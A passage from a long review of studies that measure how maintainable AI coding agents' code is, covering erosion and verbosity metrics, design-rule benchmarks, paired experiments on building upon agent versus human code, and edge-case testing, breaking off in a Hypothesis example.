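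None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, with strict solves on 14.8% of checkpoints, isolated solves on 28.1% and core solves on 66.8%. The strict rate is low partly because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Newer models have barely raised the strict rate. GPT-6 Astra has the highest on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, at 16.33%, and it solved 32 checkpoints compared with GPT-5.5's 29.

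### Erosion and verbosity

To track the code itself, Orlanski and colleagues devised two metrics. The first, structural erosion, measures how far complexity has piled up in a few large functions. Each function *f* has a complexity mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*),

where SLOC is its number of source lines. Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass at the same complexity. Then

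erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions.

The second metric is verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are flagged or cloned / all lines.

The flagged lines are those that match a list of wasteful patterns, which had 137 entries in the paper. The current list includes `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. Orlanski and colleagues drew the list partly from complaints on social media, and some of the patterns are matters of taste.

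Take a program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 100 | 25 × 10 = 250 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only A is above the threshold, so erosion is 250 / 279 = 0.90. Splitting A into four consecutive 25-line functions puts six of its 24 decision points in each, so each has a CC of 7 and a mass of 7 × 5 = 35. No function has a CC above 10 any more, so erosion falls to 0.

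The program has the same lines and decisions as before, and its erosion is 0 wherever the cuts fall. If A did four separate jobs and the cuts fall between them, the new version is easier to follow. But if the cuts fall in the middle of a calculation, the code is worse, because a reader has to trace half-finished values through four functions.

The threshold also lets small changes in code shift erosion sharply. Ten functions with a CC of exactly 10 have an erosion of 0, but adding one `if` to each raises it to 1.

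In practice, erosion usually rises because agents keep adding code to existing functions instead of splitting them. In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge, the function `main()` grew from 38 lines and a CC of 13 to 240 lines and a CC of 92 over eight checkpoints, an eighteenfold increase in mass. The first version used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. The last version read them by hand, with a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options and no shared helper function. Erosion increases with this kind of code, which few programmers would defend.

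Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

Models released since the paper are not clearly better. Their erosion scores on the leaderboard range from 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Sol, compared with 0.49 to 0.76 for the models in the paper. Erosion seems lower at higher effort settings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at a higher setting, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 0.70 to 0.56. But Snorkel AI does not say which prompt was used for each row, so some of these differences may come from the prompts.

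### The comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits (recorded changes) from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
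| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The difference in level is large, and only 18 of the 473 human repositories exceed the agents' average verbosity. The difference in rate is harder to interpret, because a step is one checkpoint for the agents and the gap between two sampled commits for the humans. Each checkpoint adds a batch of features to a small, young program. Even at late checkpoints, agents changed code equal to about 30% of the program, which would be a very large change to a mature library. The share of histories that got worse depends less on step size, and for verbosity that share differs by only 7.5 percentage points between the two groups. It would be fairer to compare the agents with people writing the same 36 programs under the same conditions, which Orlanski and colleagues did not try.

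The human figures also give reason to doubt that erosion tracks quality closely, because carefully reviewed major projects don't score better than hobby projects. Projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, average 0.33, and those with over 10,000 average 0.37. Scikit-learn, one of the projects in METR's study, scores 0.41. Some problems may need a few complicated functions.

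### What happens when agents try to improve the numbers

Erosion and verbosity are easy to change with instructions. In one experiment, Orlanski and colleagues gave agents an "anti-slop" prompt that told them to avoid oversized functions, unnecessary checks, heavy nesting and variables used only once. The table gives averages over all checkpoints, first for the plain prompt and then for the anti-slop prompt.

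| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

With a few lines of advice on code quality in the prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote code with less erosion than the average human repository. Much of the difference between agents and people therefore depends on the prompt. Code written under the quality prompts started out cleaner but still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as code written without them, except that GPT-5.4's code improved over time under the anti-slop prompt. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate also fell by 5.6 points.

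An agent may neglect a prompt that it gets only at the start of a checkpoint. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) instead gave agents feedback throughout the work. After every turn that changed code, a tool listed the changed functions with a CC above 6 and asked the agent to simplify them. A control group got the same general advice after every turn, without the measurements. On 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems, the control group finished with an average erosion between 0.05 and 0.70, depending on the model. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. Repeated feedback with measurements therefore stopped the decline, at least by this metric.

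Chapados and colleagues then checked whether the agents had merely been splitting functions, as in the worked example. In both groups, they replaced each call to a single-use helper function with the helper's own code. For three of the four models, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained, so most of their improvement depended on moving code into such helpers.

The splitting was less mechanical than in the example, though. The number of branches in those three models' code also fell by 14–21%. In a manual review of the 20 largest reductions from two of the models, 17 had divided the code into named concepts that a programmer could test separately. Chapados and colleagues were evaluating their own tool, and 20 hand-picked cases are few, but the review examines how the code was split, which erosion cannot measure. They detected no effect on correctness for any single model, but a joint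 analysis on SlopCodeBench could not rule out a small loss when agents also received coverage reports.

These results fit an old idea in software design, that a problem has some complexity programmers can move around but not remove. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested this idea by having Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to a web service under two architectures and five kinds of guidance. The total complexity of the finished systems varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the metric. The placement of that complexity, which is what erosion measures, shifted much more, mainly in the architecture where each new rule became another statement in an existing function.

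Sagenschneider also found that measures of comprehension, cost and time all favoured the architecture with more concentrated code. This runs against the assumption behind erosion, and against the author's interest as well, since Sagenschneider is affiliated with the framework behind the other architecture. It is a single application, but it shows that spreading complexity out can have a price. (Whether these metrics explain later agents' failures, or predict defects, needs separate evidence.)

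### When readability edits lower the score

The Maintainability Index has a different weakness. In *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?*, Horikawa, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.4 million commits by coding agents for messages mentioning readability, clarity or similar terms, and found 4,115 (0.3%). They could compute metrics before and after the change for 403 of those that edited Python files.

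The index fell in 56.1% of the 403 commits. Cyclomatic complexity rose in 42.7% and fell in only 9.7%, even though 42.4% of the commits in a hand-labelled sample were meant to fix complicated or overlong logic. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that agents' readability edits often reduce structural quality.

However, the median change in the index was only −0.12 points, about the effect of one extra decision point or of making a file 1.3% longer. The mean was −3.25, so a minority of commits with large drops account for most of the decline. Some of those commits may have mixed a readability edit with a new feature, since Horikawa and colleagues selected commits by their messages.

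The formula can also penalise a good edit. Splitting function A in the worked example raises total complexity from 25 to 28, because every function counts as at least one path. Those three extra paths lower the index by 0.40 points, more than three times the median drop, and the extra lines for function headers and calls lower it further. The same edit reduces erosion from 0.90 to 0. Both metrics are meant to reflect maintainability, but the split worsens one and improves the other, and neither depends on whether the split made sense.

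The study therefore can't settle whether agents made the code less readable. Horikawa and colleagues did not measure the index on human commits, which would have helped show how it responds when experienced programmers make similar edits. They also did not ask readers which version they found clearer.

### Checks for one design requirement

A general metric applies the same test to every codebase. The alternative is to decide in advance what good design means for a particular change and write a check for that. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 21 small C++ projects, called probes. Each probe tests one of nine aspects of maintainability, such as whether the agent reuses existing code or keeps separate responsibilities apart. The agent gets an ordinary request that does not mention the aspect. Hidden functional tests then check the code's behaviour, and a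 script written for that probe, called a structural oracle, checks its design.

In one probe, the agent has to extend a function called `add` to more and more types of number over three steps. Seventeen of the 23 configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested (models with or without agent tools) wrote a separate copy for each type:

```cpp
int add(int x, int y) { return x + y; }
double add(double x, double y) { return x + y; }
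// and again for float and long long
```

The oracle accepts a single definition that covers them all:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T x, T y) { return x + y; }
```

Both versions pass the functional tests, and static metrics barely distinguish them, because every function has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and the copies are too short for most clone detectors. But supporting another type requires adding another copy in the first version, while the second needs no change.

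In another probe, the task is to add a shorter way to write search filters, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The project already has code that parses and validates filters, and a good solution converts the new form and passes it to that code. A shortcut is to write a second parser. The oracle looks for signs of one, such as calls to `std::stoi`, which turns text into a number, or error names repeated outside the validation files. These simple text searches could miss a duplicate parser written in an unusual way or flag a harmless line. Zhu and colleagues tested each oracle on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using it.

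A run passes only if it satisfies both the functional tests and the oracle. The average configuration passed 36.2% of the probes and the best 57.1%. The pass rate was 53.5% on single-step probes and 20.6% on multi-step probes, in which the agent had to build on its earlier choices. Zhu and colleagues report that 64 of 483 runs (13.3%) passed the functional tests but failed the oracle. Their case-by-case table adds up to only 32 (6.6%), so the true share is uncertain.

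Pass rates by aspect ranged from 58.7% for state ownership (keeping changeable data under the control of one part of the program) to 4.3% for dependency control (avoiding unnecessary links between parts). Each figure comes from only two probes, which limits what the comparison shows. All 23 configurations passed one of the state-ownership probes, and only four passed the other. In dependency control, 44 of 46 runs failed, but according to the table only four of those 44 had passed the functional tests. The rest behaved incorrectly or did not compile, so the 4.3% mostly reflects how hard the two tasks were. The agents could read files but not compile or run anything, which made such faults more likely than in normal use.

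### Design rules from real projects

Zhu and colleagues chose the design requirements themselves, whereas *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes them from discussions between maintainers and contributors. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, covers 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. A language model searched review comments for design advice, checked whether contributors had followed it, and merged related suggestions into general rules. Human annotators then removed rules that were vague or irrelevant to the issue, leaving 1,787.

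One rule from Django requires a file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, the error that means another program holds the lock. An agent's patch caught `OSError`, a much wider class of errors, so the function could treat an unrelated failure as a locked file. In another Django case, an agent removed duplicate database results with `distinct()` and passed all the tests. Years earlier, Django's developers had merged the same fix and then reverted it because it did not work properly with the PostgreSQL database.

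For each patch and rule, three language models vote on whether the patch satisfies the rule, violates it, or falls outside its scope. The seven agents that Yu and colleagues tested satisfied every applicable rule on 32.6% to 50.2% of issues. These figures count patches to which no rule applied as failures. Excluding them raises the range to 43–57%, so roughly half of the remaining patches broke at least one rule.

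Passing the tests had almost no association with following the rules. Yu and colleagues measured this with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and found values of at most 0.12, none of them statistically significant for any agent. Errors by the judges would weaken a real association, and the judges agreed with human experts 80.8% of the time in a sample, but moderate noise is unlikely to hide a strong link. METR's first review had suggested the same result from four passing patches, while SWE-Shield has hundreds.

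An agent might break a rule because it couldn't have known about it. Some of the rules come from the review of the change that fixed the issue, and the agent can't see that review. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving agents the relevant rules and asking them to revise their patches. The share of patches with a violation fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Missing knowledge therefore explains only a small part of the problem, unless the judges wrongly flagged many of the remaining violations. Every agent except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after revising.

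Some of the projects' own accepted patches also broke the rules, but Yu and colleagues do not say how many. Without that number, it is hard to tell how much more often agents break the rules than ordinary contributors do, and how much of the violation rate comes from rules that the projects apply loosely.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) replaces the judges with tests. Each task has a functional test, a written design constraint, a second test for that constraint, and two example patches. One patch passes the functional test but breaks the constraint, which confirms that the second test catches a problem the first misses. The other passes both tests, which confirms that an agent can meet both requirements. This approach works better for rules with visible effects, such as which errors a function catches, than for rules about how to organise the code.

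## Can a later agent build on the work?

Researchers can use static metrics and design rules to predict how a later change will go. They can also test this directly by giving the code and a new task to another agent or person and recording whether the change succeeds.

It is hard to tell why an agent failed to extend existing code. Suppose an agent that wrote the branching version of the duration parser is later asked to add days and fails. The old code may have made the change harder, or the request may have been too hard for that agent anyway, and a single run isn't enough to tell which. If the same agent succeeds at the same request when it starts from the scanning version, the inherited code is the likely cause of the failure. A paired design repeats this comparison over many tasks, changing only the starting code within each pair.

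### Sequences of tasks

Most benchmarks for longer projects instead have an agent keep working on its own code. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu et al., 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from the histories of 68 Python projects. The versions in each pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Starting from the older version, the agent has up to 20 rounds to make the code pass the newer version's tests. In each round, a model acting as architect studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a model acting as programmer implements them, but neither is allowed to run the tests.

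Let *n*(*c*) be the number of tests that code *c* passes, *c*₀ the older version and *c*\* the newer one. The progress of the code after any round is

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / (*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)) if *n*(*c*) ≥ *n*(*c*₀), otherwise (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / *n*(*c*₀).

A value of 1 means that the agent has closed the gap, and −1 means that it has broken every test that passed at the start. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the *N* rounds:

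EvoScore = Σ γ*ⁱa*(*cᵢ*) / Σ γ*ⁱ*, with γ ≥ 1.

Suppose the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 120. An agent that passes 100, 110 and 120 tests after three rounds has progress values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An agent that passes 110 tests after every round stays at 0.75. Both score 0.75 when γ = 1. When γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first agent scores 0.86 and the second still scores 0.75.

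Most of the 20 models Chen and colleagues tested broke at least one previously passing test in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided regressions in more than half of the tasks. Raising γ moved the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models up the ranking and the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models down.

Chen and colleagues treat a high EvoScore as a sign of maintainable code, because badly structured code should get harder to extend. But a more capable agent would also score higher, even if its code were just as messy. Later rounds are also harder regardless of code quality, since agents tend to fix the easy tests first. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise in regressions over time, seen in 12 of the 20 models, to this. EvoScore is a reasonable measure of how well an agent sustains a project, but it doesn't isolate the effect of code quality.

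*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by running the same tasks in two ways. It divides the histories of seven projects into 98 milestones, which are feature-sized groups of commits. Agents either worked through the milestones on their own accumulating code or did each one separately on the developers' code. Scores were over 80% when agents did the milestones separately and at most 38.03% when they built on their own code. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

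The scoring formula makes this gap hard to interpret. A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of its fail-to-pass tests that the agent fixed, and precision:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

An average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests. If an early mistake breaks 100 tests and nobody repairs it, an agent that later implements a 17-test milestone perfectly can still have a precision of 18/118, or 15%. A few old mistakes can therefore lower the score on many later milestones. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate while regressions piled up. That suggests the agents' earlier code was often broken, but not that it was hard to change.

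### CodeThread: the same issue on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, avoid broken starting code as far as tests can detect it. Their method, CodeThread, splits an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They first delete the bodies of the relevant functions, keeping the names and parameters, and an agent rewrites the missing code from a language model's description. In the second step, an agent attempts the benchmark's original issue once with the rewritten functions and once with the human originals. The model, the issue and the tests are the same both times, so a difference in resolve rate should reflect who wrote the functions.

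The rewritten code qualifies for the second step only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests, which confirms that the old behaviour is back, and fails all the fail-to-pass tests. If it passed any of the fail-to-pass tests, the agent would already have solved part of the second step.

Patel and colleagues started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and FeatBench, a benchmark of new features. They write that the filter keeps a large majority of the tasks, but their full results cover only 704 tasks for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5, a little over half. The main comparison uses the 406 tasks that qualified for all four models. The table shows the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when an agent worked on agent code instead of human code. The task counts and the bottom row were calculated from the published percentages.

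| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

The rate fell in 12 of the 16 combinations and held or rose in four. Many of these differences amount to only a few tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, 3.1 points is one task, and GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench is two. GLM's 13.1-point drop on SWE-bench Pro is much stronger evidence because it represents 34 tasks. The average loss across the four models was about 5.5 points, although GPT-5 lost nothing overall. Agent code lowered the rate most on refactoring tasks (8.2 points on average) and least on bug fixes (4.1).

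An earlier abstract of the study, *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, makes the stronger claim that agent-written code "consistently" leads to more failures, but the fuller results don't support "consistently".

### What set the failures apart

The agent usually solved the issue with both versions of the starting code or failed with both. Across each model's full set of tasks, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases where the outcomes differed. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of them and only on the agent code in 35.7%. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these differences would occur by chance, but chance alone should favor each version about equally often.

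Patel and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the split cases to find out what predicted the direction of the split. The predictors included differences in cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count at both steps. They also included the overlap in the files and functions edited, and how often the other three models solved the task. The last predictor was whether the agent's first-step code changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. A language model judged this, and a human check confirmed its judgement in 48 of 50 cases.

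No static metric of the first-step code helped predict when the human code would win. For cyclomatic complexity, the odds ratio was 0.92 (95% interval 0.53 to 1.61), where 1 means no association. Changed input checks or error handling did show an association, with an odds ratio of 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92). If the human code would otherwise win 60% of the split cases (odds of 1.5 to 1), that ratio raises its share to about 73% (2.75 to 1). The human code also won more often on easier tasks, and when the agent wrote more lines in the second step building on agent code than on human code.

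Changes of this kind are easy to miss. A person might write `settings.timeout`, which raises an error if the setting doesn't exist. An agent might write `getattr(settings, "timeout", None)`, which continues with `None` instead. The two have about the same length and the same cyclomatic complexity, and they behave identically when the setting exists. The duration parser that returns `None` has a similar fault, because it doesn't raise the error that the surrounding code expects.

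The regression leaves most of the outcomes unexplained. Its McFadden *R*², which is 0 when the predictors add nothing, was 0.069. Patel and colleagues had a language model trace the failures in 262 of the cases where only the human code succeeded. The changed behaviour persisted after the second step in 85.9% of these cases but directly caused the failing test in only 20.6%. Nobody has identified why about three-quarters of them failed.

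The descriptions may have caused some of the changed error handling. In one published example, a function from the astronomy library Astropy is supposed to raise an error if its two inputs have incompatible shapes, but none of the implementation steps in the description includes this check. An agent that followed the description closely could add a check that the human code never had, and the study would then attribute the difference to the agent.

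### SWE-Maintain: broken code or awkward code?

CodeThread excludes code that visibly fails its tests, but agents working on a real project often leave such code behind. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the difficulty in later work comes from this failing code. They distinguish inherited test failures (tests from earlier tasks that already fail when the next task begins) from code debt (code that is harder to build on even when it passes its tests).

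Pan and colleagues' benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode is three tasks in the order the developers originally did them. To check that an episode is consistent, Pan and colleagues replay the developers' patches and confirm that all tests so far pass after each one, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during an evaluation, the agent's code must be responsible.

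An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier patches and once on top of its own. Each task runs in a new session, so only the files carry over. Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash), produced 1,996 pairs of runs. The first task starts from identical code in both settings, which provides a check on chance variation. On that task, the runs that went on to use the agent's own code scored 1.8 points higher.

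Agents solved later tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. It was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. The table splits the results by the state of the agent's own code at the start of the task.

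| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success including earlier tests, developers' code → own code | Difference | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% → 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% → 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% → 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Earlier tests pass, new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% → 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

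Two-thirds of the starting states already failed earlier tests. The 21.9-point loss in that group is partly due to the scoring, since an agent gets no credit for the new task unless it also repairs old failures it can't see. The 7.6-point loss on the new task alone is more informative, because it shows that broken code also hinders new work.

One episode comes from unidiff, a library that reads files listing changes to code. The first task was to add a function that accepts those changes as a piece of text. The developers made the text behave like an open file, and the agent cut it into lines:

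```python
return cls(StringIO(data))       # developers
return cls(data.splitlines())    # agent
```

Cutting the text drops the line endings, and the agent's version failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the main constructor accept text as well. The agent used `StringIO` and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed again.

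In the group that passed all earlier tests, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, with an interval of −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave consists mainly of failing tests, and that any disadvantage of working code is at most half a point. That limit applies only to the combined measure. For the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6, so a modest loss is still possible.

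Code that passes its tests can still cause later code to fail. One task was to make the parse_crontab library support Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent changed only its existing uses. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When later code from the project's history used `xrange` again, 8 of 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

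In the passing group, more tasks succeeded only on the agent's code (53) than only on the developers' (36). Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and cognitive complexity, and none predicted the 36 failures on the agent's code. With so few cases, though, they could have detected only a strong association.

The two-thirds figure depends heavily on how capable the agents were. On average they solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so about 57% of the second tasks started from failing code, regardless of its style. Stronger agents would leave fewer failures. The agents also never saw the tests from earlier tasks. If a team adds each task's tests to the project, the next agent has a chance to notice and fix the failures.

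### Why the two results differ

In CodeThread, agents scored about 5.5 points lower when they built on inherited code, even though that code had passed its tests. SWE-Maintain found no drop in what looks like the same situation.

The two studies use different tests, however. SWE-Maintain's earlier tests include each task's fail-to-pass tests, so code that passes them has been checked for the behavior the agent was asked to write. CodeThread relies on whatever tests the benchmark already has, and these may barely exercise the rewritten functions. Some of its passing code probably contains faults that no test detects, and the changed error handling seems to be one of them. If so, the studies agree more than they seem to, because later agents have trouble with code that behaves wrongly, and SWE-Maintain's tests catch more of that code beforehand.

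SWE-Maintain's tasks are also much smaller. Its median project has 1,744 lines, and the median reference patch changes 17 lines in one file. In CodeThread's selection from SWE-bench Pro, the second step changes 5.2 files and 10.7 functions on average. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 70 of the four models' combined net loss of 89 tasks. Without it, the average loss is about 3.2 points, which is within SWE-Maintain's interval for the new task alone.

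The two studies tested entirely different models, and CodeThread's results ranged from no net loss for GPT-5 to a loss of 9.6 points for GLM 4.7. A different choice of models could have removed the disagreement. Neither study used the strongest models now available.

Selection also affects the results. SWE-Maintain's passing group includes only episodes in which the agent had completed the earlier tasks, and those episodes were easier. Even when building on the developers' code, agents succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks in that group, compared with 23.7% in the failing group. Nobody knows whether working agent code for the harder tasks would have been as easy to extend. CodeThread's filter is also biased because it discards rewrites that happened to fix the upcoming bug.

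Both designs also favour human code, because the later tasks and most of the tests came from the human version. The parse_crontab failure, for example, occurred because later developers relied on a name that earlier developers had defined. An agent's solution could be just as good in general and still fit the project's later development less well. This bias would exaggerate any disadvantage of agent code in both studies, so it makes SWE-Maintain's finding of no disadvantage more credible and CodeThread's finding of a loss less credible.

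Test strength and task size seem the most likely explanations, because the data give some support to both. Rerunning CodeThread with stronger tests of the rewritten functions would help settle the question. So far, there is good evidence that broken code hampers later agents, but little evidence that correct code does so when it is complicated. Two or three steps may be too few for bad structure to do much harm. SlopCodeBench runs for up to eight stages, but it has no human-written starting code for comparison.

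### When the successor is a person

People still do most of the later work on agents' code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) puts their share of the maintenance at about 83%, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) attributes to people almost nine in ten of the commits that later modified the code.

Records of these changes are a poor measure of maintainability. In the study of maintenance, AI-generated files changed less often than human ones. The code may be stable, or few people may use it or understand it well enough to change it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* reports that, depending on the method, the same code by the agent Devin can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner. Results also differ widely between projects. In one, later commits modified 17.2% of the human-supervised agent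 lines and 93.2% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73.3% and 1.3%.

Researchers can avoid these problems by running an experiment in which they decide who works on which code. For *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions that added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, 39 written with an AI assistant and 37 without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned 75 other participants to each extend one of these solutions without AI. Forty received AI-assisted code and 35 received code written without AI.

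The median time was 136 minutes on the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the other code. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code, so it is compatible with no effect. The extended programs averaged 8.49 and 8.44 respectively on CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that is lower when code shows signs of bad structure. Median test coverage was 70% in both groups, and participants felt about equally productive.

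The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. The upper end of the interval, 38 minutes, would be a 22% slowdown. Timing was also imprecise, because about half of all participants did not finish in one sitting and many estimated their hours from memory.

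Participants in the first phase chose whether to use an assistant instead of being randomly assigned, and the AI-assisted group contained more Java beginners. Borg and colleagues adjusted for skill in a second analysis, which also found no clear effect on time. It did find a statistically credible but very small gain of 0.10 points in CodeHealth when the original author was a habitual AI user.

Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the result applies to working code. Both this study and SWE-Maintain, in its passing group, found no clear disadvantage for such code. The result may not carry over to today's agents, because the first-phase participants worked in late 2024, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

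A newer experiment did use an agent, but the same people directed the agent and later extended the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The other half had a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. All then answered questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add three features, with only the chatbot to help.

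The agent users built more accurate games at first but understood their code much less well. They did only slightly better on the added features, despite starting from more accurate games. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the agent users did worse on the added features. This comparison is weaker evidence because the tool each student had affected the accuracy of their first version. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models.

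Reading the agent's work helped somewhat. Students who approved its edits file by file understood their code better than those who accepted everything automatically, although they still scored below the chatbot group's average. They also tended to know more about web programming already, which could explain part of the difference. Static metrics and tests can't detect this loss of understanding, since it depends on whether anyone has read the code. *Echoes of AI* couldn't have detected it either, because everyone in its second phase was new to the code.

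## How is the handling of edge cases measured?

In Patel and colleagues' comparison of agent and human starting code, a change in how functions check their inputs or handle errors was the only trait of the inherited code that helped predict later failures. Such a change makes a difference only for unusual inputs, and ordinary tests contain few of them. Most methods for measuring edge-case handling therefore search for inputs that the existing tests leave out.

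### Why ordinary tests miss rare inputs

Suppose a function gives the wrong result for a share *p* of its inputs. The chance that *n* random tests include at least one of those inputs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1 input in 1,000, 100 random tests have a 9.5% chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 2,995 tests, or about 3/*p* for a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs. If 3,000 random tests all pass, the fault rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but only among inputs like those tested. For example, users often leave web form fields blank, but random strings are almost never empty.

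Programmers tend to choose typical examples for their tests. For example, all three tests for the duration parser use well-formed text with ordinary values.

### Boundary values and fuzzing

Boundary-value testing chooses inputs at the points where the required behaviour changes, and just to either side of them. Mistakes are common there because it is easy to write `>=` instead of `>` or to forget the empty case. If the duration parser had to reject anything over 24 hours, a tester would try "23h59m", "24h" and "24h1m". A parser that used `>=` instead of `>` would wrongly reject only exactly 24 hours. The three boundary tests would always find this fault, while 100 random tests drawn from the 2,881 whole-minute durations from zero to 48 hours would find it about 3% of the time.

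The tester has to know where the boundaries are, however, and code can have boundaries that its description doesn't mention. Fuzzing doesn't require this knowledge. A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, often by making small random changes to valid ones, and checks for crashes. Some fuzzers also keep any input that reaches new code and change it further. A fuzzer might turn "1h30m" into "1h30", "h30m" or "-1h30m". It would quickly expose the lookup version of the parser, which crashes on nearly everything, but it would find nothing wrong with the scanning version, which returns 300 for "-5m" without any error.

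### Property-based testing on the duration parser

Property-based testing also generates inputs, but it checks the results against a rule. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer for each input, only something that must be true of all of them. For the duration parser, one such rule is that formatting a number of seconds as text and parsing the text gives back the same number. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, the rule takes a few lines:

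```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def format_duration(seconds):
    hours, rest = divmod(seconds, 3600)
    return f"{hours}h{rest // 60}m"

@given(st.integers(0, 10_000_000))
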